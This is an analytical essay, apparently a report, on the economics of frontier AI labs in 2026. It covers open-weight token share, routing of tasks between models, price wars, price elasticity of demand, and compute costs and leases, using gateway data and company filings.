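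Usage of open-weight models grew very quickly in 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they passed half of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. Their share of spending has stayed much lower.

| Gateway and period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | Vercel |
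| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | Vercel |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | no figure | Kitson |
| OpenRouter, week of December 1, 2025 | 31% | no figure | OpenRouter |
| OpenRouter, week of November 9, 2026 | 73% | just over a quarter | OpenRouter |

Gateways cover a small and unusual part of the market. Their customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they may be quicker than others to try a cheap model. Gateways also miss much of the use of open models. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". He notes that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customized models alone. OpenRouter processed about 36 trillion a day across all models in late November. Token counts can also exaggerate adoption,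 since a few heavy users can produce most of the tokens. Only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

### Sending each task to a suitable model

Open models can process most of the tokens but earn little of the money because customers send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to a frontier model, a practice called routing. Vercel finds that buyers first decide what a task requires and then choose by price among the models that can do it. In coding, DeepSeek's models processed nearly a third of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending.

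Suppose a customer has 100 tasks and pays a frontier lab $10 for each, or $1,000 in all. The customer then moves 80 of them to an open model that can do them for $1 each. The lab now receives $200, the company that hosts the open model receives $80, and the customer saves $720. The lab still has the best model available, and the customer gets the same work done, but the lab has lost 80% of its revenue from that customer. It may be able to recover part of the loss by charging more for the remaining 20 tasks. When one price covered every task, the lab had to keep it low enough for the easy ones, but now it can set the price according to how much better its model does the remaining 20.

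Customers no longer have to choose a model for each task themselves, because software can do it for them. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* describes this routing as a standard feature of products from Vercel, the coding tool Cursor, the data company Databricks and others. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume users spread their work across more than 30 models on average, and finds no loyalty to particular open-model developers. Google's new agent for office work chooses between Google's and Anthropic's models based on quality and cost. Patience argues that whoever makes this choice for customers owns the relationship with them. A lab whose model is accessed through another company's router would then have to compete anew for each task.

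Routing work to cheaper models lowers the average price even if no seller changes its price list. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July, and Vercel attributes the whole decline to changes in which models customers used. This effect is separate from the yearly fall in the price of a given level of capability, although cheaper models give customers more reason to route work away from frontier models.

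So far the leaders have lost volume faster than revenue. Spending on Vercel's gateway rose 37% in July, so a lab could lose share and still earn more than in June. OpenRouter's data are less encouraging for developers. From early January to late November, paid tokens on its gateway grew 52-fold and spending 8.4-fold, but since early October weekly spending has not kept pace with usage. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have begun to manage their AI costs more urgently.

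#### Why customers were slow to switch

In 2025, customers used open models much less than the models' prices and benchmark scores would suggest. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter, at roughly six times the price of open ones. Some customers paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving this demand to the better open models would have saved users about $24.8 billion in 2025 if the whole market behaved like OpenRouter's customers. They suggest switching costs, brand loyalty and poor information as possible reasons customers didn't switch.

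A simpler reason could be that the benchmarks missed something customers cared about, as the comparison with private tests suggests. Events in 2026 also support this explanation. The open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter more than doubled within a year, which was probably too short a time for brands or switching costs to change much. OpenRouter attributes the rise to open models becoming good enough to work as agents. If that is right, customers had been waiting for better open models, and the old price premium was less secure than it would have been if it had rested on habit or loyalty.

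### Why the leaders may keep charging more

Anthropic is the best evidence against the commodity argument. Its revenue grew rapidly through the first half of 2026 while its prices stayed far above those of open models, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter. Nicolas cites two estimates, both based on its prospectus, of its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. The company's own accounts give about 85% for the first nine months of 2026. One analyst, who included payments to cloud partners and the compute used by free users in those costs, arrived at about 65%. Customers were therefore paying roughly three to seven times what it cost to serve them, whereas Bertrand competition would have pushed prices down to about cost.

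Competition between closed labs has not removed that margin either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both launched on OpenRouter in November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. One explanation is the shortage of chips. Another is that the labs set prices repeatedly, whereas the theory assumes they do so only once, as Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge. A lab that expects its rival to match any price cut within days has little reason to make one, even if the two have never discussed prices. Narayanan and Kapur think competition from cheaper models makes such restraint unlikely to last.

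They also regard current margins as temporary. In their view, customers have a reason to pay for the newest model while expensive training runs keep producing better ones, but once progress slows, rivals catch up and margins shrink. This may prove correct, but it is hard to test in the meantime because any profit today can count as temporary. It also implies that low revenue would come with slower progress at the frontier, so the scenario in this article requires AI to become transformative before progress slows.

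#### Prices can recover after a price war

Chinese developers began a price war in May 2024. Within about two weeks, DeepSeek set its price at a hundredth of GPT-4 Turbo's, Alibaba cut prices by 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. According to 心怡, start-ups could not keep up because their inference cost more than the large companies were charging, and in January 2025 one of them, 01.AI, gave up training very large models. The remaining companies then raised their prices. A review of 17 Chinese vendors in August 2025 found that more than 70% were doing so. In February 2026, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) raised API prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5, and in July, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as the standard price of Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet.

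Each time the rival raises its price, the most the leader can charge also rises, because the formula for that limit includes the rival's price. Vercel reports that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 were the first open-weight models to win significant volume at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. 心怡 still expects the survivors to earn only slim profits, as producers of oil and other commodities do. If a developer publishes its weights, any host with enough chips can also sell the same model for less.

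#### Open releases may stop

The supply of new open models depends on companies that often earn nothing from them directly. Patience observes that Meta now has one frontier-level model to sell and another to give away, and makes no money directly from either. Nvidia benefits because free models increase demand for its chips. Developers that rely on model sales have less reason to give models away, and some have begun to withhold the weights of some models. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. Z.ai sells a closed model, GLM 5.3 Prime, alongside its open ones.

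Governments could also restrict open models. OpenAI and Anthropic warned American policymakers about Chinese open models in July 2026, while nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block them, according to 心怡. If new open releases stopped, people could keep using the weights they already had. But those models would fall further behind with each new frontier release, and the leading developers could charge more again.

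#### Weights are only part of the product

A customer who downloads a model still needs machines to run it on. Kimi K3 requires at least eight servers with eight GPUs each, according to NeuronFeed, which puts it beyond the reach of most organizations. The weights also come without the customer's private data, and without staff to connect the model to existing systems or fix it when it fails. A frontier lab can sell a model, compute and support as a package, but so can other companies. Hosting companies rent out open models by the token, and OpenRouter's count of inference providers rose from 78 to 131 in a year. The need for compute and support may therefore protect the revenue of cloud companies and software vendors better than that of labs.

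#### A lead of a few months may be enough

Nicolas makes the most direct case for the labs. He grants that any single model becomes a commodity within three or four months. But Anthropic and OpenAI release new models every eight weeks at the median, so by the time an open model catches up with one, customers can already buy its successor. Closed models on OpenRouter cost 4.3 times as much as open ones in January and 6.2 times as much in October, though both became cheaper. He adds that the two labs' share of corporate AI spending rose from 67% to 86% in a year.

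The price ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because open models' average price fell partly as a result of customers sending them so much easy work. That could lower the average without anyone paying a higher premium for the same task. In early December, a small DeepSeek model processed nearly eight times as many tokens in a week as Claude Opus 5.5, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. A high share for two labs also does not secure either one's revenue. On November 30, OpenRouter customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

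Still, a permanent lead of four months could support high revenue indefinitely if four months of progress always made new and valuable tasks possible. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes the market this way, with closed models opening up ever more valuable work and open models in "perpetual catch-up". The leader would then often be in the situation shown in the last row of the table, where it can charge up to $95. If most of the valuable work came within reach of every model, four months of progress would mean 99% instead of 98%, and the same lead would be worth $2. The outcome depends on how much valuable work remains beyond the reach of open models. In litigation, trading or cyber defense, such work may never run out, because a customer gains by having a better model than its opponent and might keep paying a high price for even a narrow lead.

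## Falling prices for AI and for the work it does

A lab that stays ahead of its rivals still sells in a market where the price of any given AI capability drops within months. This lowers the lab's revenue if customers buy only a little more in response. The work that AI does can also get cheaper. If AI makes software or legal advice plentiful, its price falls, and businesses that sell it have less reason to pay for a model.

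### How fast AI gets cheaper

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at different dates over three years. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), finds that electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never got cheaper so quickly.

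Prices fall fastest when an ability is new. Right after a model first reaches a given score, the cost of matching it drops by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it drops by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology remove it. If so, a lab can charge a high price for only a few months. A customer that takes a year to approve a purchase may pay less than a tenth of the original price for the same performance.

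Estimates of how fast prices fall vary with the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a five- to tenfold fall each year. The lowest estimate is from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which matched about 21,000 list prices for more than 3,000 models to benchmark scores. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. The estimates probably differ because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can do the job, while Zhu's index covers models of every price. Zhu's figure also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes it by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the estimate.

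Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and their token use grew faster than the price per token fell. This helps labs that charge by the token, because a customer with the same task may pay as much as before.

### What customers actually pay

None of these estimates measures what the average customer pays, because customers can spend the savings on a better model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen a thousandfold in two years. Yet throughout 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens, because they moved to better models. On a quality index from 0 to 1, the model behind the median token they bought rose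 from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. Developers also helped to keep the average steady by launching each new model at about the price of the one it replaced, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet.

The average price also fell in 2026. American businesses that use the payments company Ramp paid $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents by September, according to *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, said that labs had cut prices and customers had moved to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, as companies made mid-range models the default for their staff. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used open-weight or Chinese models, so most of the switching must have been to cheaper models from the leading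 American developers. Kitson reports that the average price fell 23.2% in August alone on Vercel's gateway, where open-weight models are far more popular. Together with July's decline, the drop was about a third in two months.

| What the measure follows | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13-fold fall a year | Roodman and Bye |
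| List prices of all models, adjusted for quality | 2025–2026 | About 52% fall a year | Zhu |
| List prices of the same models over time | 2025–2026 | About 10% fall a year | Zhu |
| Average price paid on OpenRouter | 2025 | Little change | Demirer and colleagues |
| Average price of closed models on OpenRouter | January–October 2026 | 57% fall | Nicolas |
| Average price of open models on OpenRouter | January–October 2026 | 70% fall | Nicolas |
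| Average price paid by businesses on Ramp | March–September 2026 | 41% fall | Roytburg |

The average prices per token for 2026 may exaggerate how much cheaper AI became for buyers. Agents reread their earlier work many times during a task, and developers charge much less for text that a model has already processed. As agents account for more usage, the average price per token can fall even if every price stays the same and each task costs as much as before.

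### When a price cut raises revenue

Revenue is price times usage. If the price elasticity of demand is a constant e, usage is proportional to the price p raised to the power −e, so revenue R follows

R ∝ p × p^(−e) = p^(1 − e)

The exponent is positive when e is below one and negative when e is above one. A 13-fold price fall has these effects:

| Elasticity (e) | Usage after one year | Revenue after one year | Revenue after two years at the same rate |
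|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | 28% of the original | 8% |
| 0.7 | 6 times | 46% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 13 times | 100% | 100% |
| 1.3 | 28 times | 216% | 466% |

Because the price falls so much, a modest difference in the elasticity of demand determines whether revenue more than doubles in a year or falls by more than half.

The cases above one are known as the Jevons effect, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. People often use the term more loosely. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, describes it as consumption increasing when a resource gets cheaper. But usage increases in every row of the table, including those where the developer loses most of its revenue, so rising token counts don't show that price cuts increase usage enough to make up for the lower price.

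Elasticity probably changes as prices fall. It is pushed down because existing uses need only so much work. A company with 500 contracts to review might have a model check each one three times if the price drops far enough, but it is unlikely to want 28 checks. Very low prices can also push elasticity up by making new uses worthwhile, such as having an agent search a company's whole archive every night.

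### Measured responses to price

#### Demand for the same model from different hosts

Demirer and colleagues estimated elasticity from daily data on open-weight models sold through OpenRouter in 2025. Several companies host the same model at different prices, which let the researchers hold the model constant and gave an estimate of 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also removes lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Comparing expensive models with cheap ones gives only 0.55, because better models both cost more and attract more users.

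The estimated elasticity of 1.11 would imply a weak Jevons effect, but its standard error is 0.22, so the true figure could easily be below one. More importantly, it measures the response when one host cuts its price, whether or not the others do. Some of the extra usage comes from customers of other hosts and would not appear if all hosts cut prices together. Demirer and colleagues conclude that elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, at least in the short run. They leave open the possibility of a larger response over several years, since companies take time to decide how to use AI. OpenRouter's software also often chooses the host, taking price into account, so some of the measured response may not come from customers' own decisions.

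Labs start price wars that lose them money partly because demand for one lab's models is more elastic than demand for the whole market. Suppose the elasticity is 3 for one lab, because customers readily switch, and 0.7 for the market. A lab that halves its price while its rivals keep theirs unchanged quadruples its revenue. If the rivals then halve their prices too, each lab's revenue falls to about 81% of its original level.

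#### The price cuts of 2026

The leading developers cut prices repeatedly from late June. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a temporary discount, and within days xAI, OpenAI and Meta released new models at competitive prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 and that he would happily go lower. By early September OpenAI had cut the price of Luna, its cheaper GPT-5.6 model, by 80%. With the release of GPT-6 later that month, it halved the cost of its Sol and Luna models for top business customers. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. Mills notes that xAI launched Grok 4.7 as a bargain, but the OpenAI and Anthropic releases removed much of its price advantage within a day.

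Anthropic announced price cuts in August, though in July 研外之意 had argued in *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* ("OpenAI's price war: history wrote the ending long ago") that it didn't need to join the price war. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses, which the article said wanted stability and security and would buy the same number of tokens whether prices fell or rose by 75%. That would be an elasticity of zero, and any price cut would lose money. But the businesses on Ramp did respond to cost when they moved their staff to cheaper models.

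Usage rose after prices fell, but revenue rose much less. In one month in mid-2026, OpenAI's token volume on Vercel's gateway nearly doubled, while the value of those tokens at list prices rose only about 15%, so the average list price per token must have fallen by about 40%. If the lower price caused all of the extra usage, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.25. That probably overstates elasticity for the market, since some of the extra usage may have come from rivals' customers or from people who wanted to try a new model.

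Ramp's data suggest a weaker response. From the beginning of August to early September, the price that businesses using Ramp paid fell 38% for OpenAI's models and 22% for Anthropic's. The top 1% of spenders, who supply about 80% of the two labs' enterprise revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, puts growth in spending at 1.5% across August and September, down from 42% in July, although token volumes kept rising. If spending stays flat while prices fall, the price elasticity of demand appears to be about one. It would be lower if new customers were arriving at the same time, because they would have increased spending even without a price cut.

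Other evidence is more favorable to the labs. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company's enterprise revenue grew 32% from June to July, though Roytburg thinks this came from a larger share of the market. Citadel Securities told clients that cheaper tokens were increasing total AI spending. Ramp's customers may not be representative of the whole market, and two months is a short time for companies to find new uses for a cheaper tool.

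Price cuts also explain little of Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter. According to SnipVote, the company estimates in its filing that the cuts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Even if the whole reduction came in the third quarter, revenue without the cuts would have been $17.6 billion instead of $17 billion, and growth would have been 52% instead of 47%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%. A lab can lose more revenue when customers choose cheaper models than when it cuts its own prices, and the filing's figure may not include that loss.

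#### Whether the lower prices can last

Prices could rise again if investors have been paying for part of the reduction. 研外之意 contrasts OpenAI with Amazon's cloud business, which cut prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018 and made a profit throughout, because its costs were falling too. OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That loss includes research and training, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sold tokens below cost. Anthropic's high gross margins suggest that its token prices were well above the cost of serving customers. 研外之意 also cites a report that OpenAI had found a way to halve its inference costs, which would let it charge less without losing money on each token.

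### When the work itself gets cheaper

Friar would like OpenAI to charge enterprise customers only for completed work instead of by the token. OpenAI's revenue would then depend less on token prices and more on the price of the work.

AI could lower the price of the work it does, so multiplying the jobs it could do by today's wages, as people often do, may overestimate its future revenue. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, imagines a gigawatt of compute running about a million AI white-collar workers, who would earn $100 billion a year at $100,000 each. His guest Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, replies that a million new software engineers would also lower the price of a software engineer.

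How far the price of software engineering falls depends on the elasticity of demand for it. Suppose 2 million human engineers earn $100,000 each, and all of them stay in the job when equally good AI workers join them. (The figures are invented.) The table shows what one million and ten million AI workers would earn. Ten million would need about ten gigawatts, roughly what Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined by the end of 2026.

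| Elasticity of demand for engineering | Yearly price per worker, 1 million AI workers | AI's total earnings | Yearly price per worker, 10 million AI workers | AI's total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price assumed not to change | $100,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $82,000 | $82 billion | $41,000 | $408 billion |
| 1 | $67,000 | $67 billion | $17,000 | $167 billion |
| 0.5 | $44,000 | $44 billion | $2,800 | $28 billion |

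Today's wages overestimate what one million AI workers would earn, but the estimate is of the right order of magnitude. For ten million workers, it is too high by a factor of 2.5 even when demand is quite elastic, and by a factor of six when elasticity is one. In that last case, the world spends the same $200 billion on software engineering however many workers there are, so AI could not earn more than that even if every human engineer left. In the bottom row, ten million AI workers earn less in total than one million would. Sellers would stop adding workers well before that point, because the compute for each worker costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year on Dylan Patel's figures. The model developer would also receive only part of these earnings if another company sold the finished work.

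The same thing can happen to a single task. Suppose the law firm in the earlier example values a contract review at $1,000 because its client pays that much. A business can keep the gain from AI only while its competitors lack the same tool, so once every law firm has the model, competition might bring the fee down to $60. No firm will then pay more than $60 for the model's help, even though the review is just as useful to the client.

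#### Why automated work can take a smaller share of spending

The economist William Baumol described a related effect in the 1960s, now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' pay still has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or people would stop becoming musicians, so concerts get more expensive relative to manufactured goods. An activity that is hard to automate can take up a growing share of spending only because everything else has become cheaper.

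The effect matters to AI developers mainly because spending on automated activities can fall even as people buy more of them. Suppose an economy spends $50 on work AI can do and $50 on work only people can do. AI takes over the first kind of work from people and cuts its price by 90%, and people buy twice as much of it. The original amount would now cost $5, so spending on twice as much falls from $50 to $10. If people spend the $40 they save on the other kind of work, its share of spending rises from 50% to 90%. A developer that collected every dollar spent on the automated work would then receive a tenth of all spending.

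Farming followed this path in rich countries. Machines replaced most farm workers and output grew, but food came to take a much smaller share of household budgets because people eat only a little more when food gets cheaper. Where demand is more elastic, the automated activity can take a larger share of spending. Software may be such a case, since organizations have long had more ideas for programs than they could afford to build. Baumol's effect also weakens as AI learns to do more, because less unautomated work remains for people to spend the savings on. If AI could do almost everything, spending would move toward whatever remained scarce, which might be land, energy or compute.

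### Gains that revenue and GDP miss

When a price falls, customers save what the developer loses on existing usage. If customers make a million requests at $5 each and the price drops to $1, $4 million that would have gone to the developer stays with them. They also benefit from any additional requests they make at the lower price. These gains add to consumer surplus, but no one records them as revenue.

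Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out the surplus too, because it values goods and services at the prices buyers pay. It would therefore include what American users pay for AI but not the $172 billion a year in surplus that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for them.

Statisticians can correct for falling prices when they calculate real GDP, which measures the quantity of output. If the fee for a contract review drops from $1,000 to $60, a good price index shows that the client is getting the same review for less. But statistical agencies usually measure software prices by following the same product over time. When customers move to a new model that does the same job for a tenth of the price, this method can record no change. Zhu calculates that it misses 87% of the fall in quality-adjusted AI prices. Real output of AI services and productivity in the industry would then look much lower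 than they are.

### Whether demand can outrun falling prices

So far the calculations have held demand fixed apart from its response to price. Better models can also make people want more AI at any given price, because the models can do things that no earlier model could. If this raises demand by a factor g, revenue changes by

g × p^(1 − e)

With an elasticity of 0.7 and a 13-fold price fall, g has to be about 2.2 for revenue to stay the same, meaning that customers would have to want about 2.2 times as much AI each year at unchanged prices. The labs' combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 while the price of a given level of capability fell steeply, so either demand must have grown faster than prices fell or elasticity was well above one.

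The timing suggests that new abilities mattered more than low prices. Peterson lists Anthropic's announced run rate as $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. Businesses on Ramp paid their highest average price during those months, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. Revenue grew fastest when customers were paying the most, and growth slowed in the third quarter as prices fell. OpenRouter's traffic also suggests new uses. Its weekly volume grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. OpenRouter attributes this mainly to autonomous agents, whose share of tokens rose from 19% to 79%. Lower prices surely helped, since an agent that rereads its work a hundred times would otherwise cost too much to run, but they would not by themselves have made earlier models able to do the work.

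More usage by existing customers does not always increase revenue. Peterson cites OpenAI's finding that companies already using ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as many output tokens by March 2026, but those companies pay by subscription, not by the token.

New models have also raised prices only briefly. Anthropic's average price on Ramp jumped with Fable 5, and OpenAI's jumped with Sol in July, but both then fell back. Kharazian explained that companies will pay high prices, but that mid-range models "are also really good". A lab in this position has to keep adding abilities that customers value and cannot yet buy for less. If elasticity stays at 0.7 and prices keep falling 13-fold a year, after five years customers would have to want 47 times as much AI at any given price to keep revenue level.

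## Value taken by compute owners, applications and users

Even when demand for a lab's models is strong, most of the value they create may go to others. The lab rents compute, often sells through a cloud platform or another company's application, and serves customers who may gain far more than they pay. Compute costs reduce only the lab's profit, while the value kept by applications and customers reduces its revenue.

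### What scarce compute costs

When compute is plentiful, suppliers compete and its price stays near the cost of providing it. When it is scarce, the price depends on what rival bidders could earn from it. Suppose a company that hosts open-weight models can earn $15 million a year from a megawatt, one lab can earn $30 million, and the leading lab can earn $50 million. If only one megawatt is for sale, the leader has to pay just over $30 million to outbid the other lab. If the second lab's models improve until it could also earn $50 million, the price rises to nearly $50 million, and almost all the earnings go to the owner of the compute. Competition between labs can therefore benefit compute suppliers as well as the labs' customers.

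In August 2026, Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that using a megawatt of data center capacity for a year usually cost $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million in revenue from that amount of capacity. SpaceX, which had completed data centers available to rent, was charging $25 million to $40 million. Patel's company sells research on the chip and data center industry, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but company filings allow a partial check of these figures.

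The SpaceX prices look about right. Anthropic announced in May that it would rent more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs from SpaceX. A month later, SpaceX's prospectus listed a price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). If the additional GPUs each use as much power as the others, the lease covers about 440 megawatts at $34 million per megawatt a year. Newer chips use more power, which would lower the price per megawatt. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs, The Next Web reports. That is more than twice Anthropic's price per GPU, but Google's terms do not include the number of megawatts.

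The $50 million in revenue is also plausible if it counts only the megawatts that serve customers. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic began 2026 with less than 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5. If it averaged 3.5 in the third quarter, it earned about $19 million a year per megawatt and spent about $11 million. He also estimates that labs use 40% of their compute to serve customers, which would put Anthropic's revenue at about $48 million per megawatt used for that purpose. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic may use a smaller share to serve customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development in the first half of the year.

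The average cost combines contracts with very different prices. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, including $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. SpaceX received almost the same amount from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. At $34 million per megawatt a year, $5.0 billion a quarter would pay for about 590 megawatts. The other 2.9 gigawatts would then have cost only about $7 million per megawatt, well below Dylan Patel's usual range. Either Anthropic's long-term contracts are unusually cheap or it had less capacity than he thinks.

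Most compute is cheaper than SpaceX's because of how companies finance it. A typical builder needs a customer's signed commitment before it can borrow the money for a data center, so it agrees on a price long before the chips are running. SpaceX and Meta can pay for construction themselves and wait to sell the compute until someone urgently needs it. Dylan Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. But he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to obtain 70% of the world's compute in 2028.

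Data center owners may have to share these gains with their suppliers. If SpaceX can rent out a megawatt of finished data center capacity for $40 million, Nvidia has a reason to charge more for its chips, and the memory makers SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung have a reason to charge Nvidia more. Dylan Patel says that memory companies made nothing from AI in 2023 but now capture much more value than TSMC, which has raised its prices slowly. In 2023, the labs sold tokens for less than they cost to serve, so chip and factory owners collected nearly all the income while investors covered the labs' losses.

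Fortune (2026) calculated that SpaceX's original leases to Anthropic and Google could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. In October, SpaceX reported its first profit since its shares began trading, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to the AI business. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. That is about $17 billion, more than the $13 billion OpenAI earned from all its customers.

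Suppliers can also profit as investors and lenders. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April. Fortune (2026) notes that Amazon's accounts at that time still valued Anthropic at less than half the valuation set in May. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded more income from this investment in one quarter than it earned from advertising. The chip company Broadcom finances Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes at 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Google does so, a missed target could leave Anthropic with less money for compute.

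### Lost profit and lost revenue

Expensive compute lowers a lab's profit, but it lowers revenue only if it limits how much the lab can sell or if compute owners use their compute to sell AI themselves.

Suppose a lab rents 1,000 megawatts at $12 million each. It uses 400 of them to serve customers, who pay $50 million for the output of each, and the rest for research and training. The table shows how the lab could respond if the price of compute doubles to $24 million. (The figures are invented but close to Dylan Patel's.)

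| Response | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Revenue | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None needed (old price) | 400 MW | 600 MW | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| Rent the same amount | 400 MW | 600 MW | $20 billion | $24 billion |
| Halve everything | 200 MW | 300 MW | $10 billion | $12 billion |
| Cut only research | 400 MW | 100 MW | $20 billion | $12 billion |

If the lab rents the same amount of compute, its customers and revenue are unaffected, but it now loses money. If it halves all its compute, it loses half its revenue. If it cuts only research compute, it protects this year's sales, but its next model will probably be worse and bring in less.

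Anthropic's revenue rose in the third quarter, but its operating result fell from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss mainly to short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nolan adds that the adjusted margin, which excludes the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. If Anthropic had bought the same $5.0 billion of short-term compute at half the price, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion on the same revenue. The expensive compute probably increased revenue, because it let the company serve more customers when demand was high.

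Suppliers could still limit Anthropic's sales by withdrawing capacity. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that run to January and March 2027. Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic, rather than SpaceX, to end the agreements, because SpaceX's compute is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term leases.

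Anthropic may not receive all the compute it has leased. About $214 billion of its $895 billion in commitments is in contracts that a party can already terminate or that depend on conditions such as the supplier raising money or obtaining permits. If a project failed, Anthropic would not have to pay for it, but might not have enough compute to meet demand.

A shortage that affects every lab could raise their combined revenue. If the price elasticity of demand for the whole market is 0.7, halving the supply of tokens would multiply their price by about 2.7 and total revenue by about 1.35. But if only one lab runs short, its customers can go to a rival, so that lab loses sales and can't raise its price much.

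Anthropic's cloud contracts also make a fall in revenue from any other cause more dangerous. Kahn reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had committed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, while its customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic must pay much of the $475 billion even if its customers use little. It has begun offering discounts to customers who sign multiyear contracts with a minimum spend, which makes its revenue more secure but lowers the price per token.

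#### When compute owners sell AI themselves

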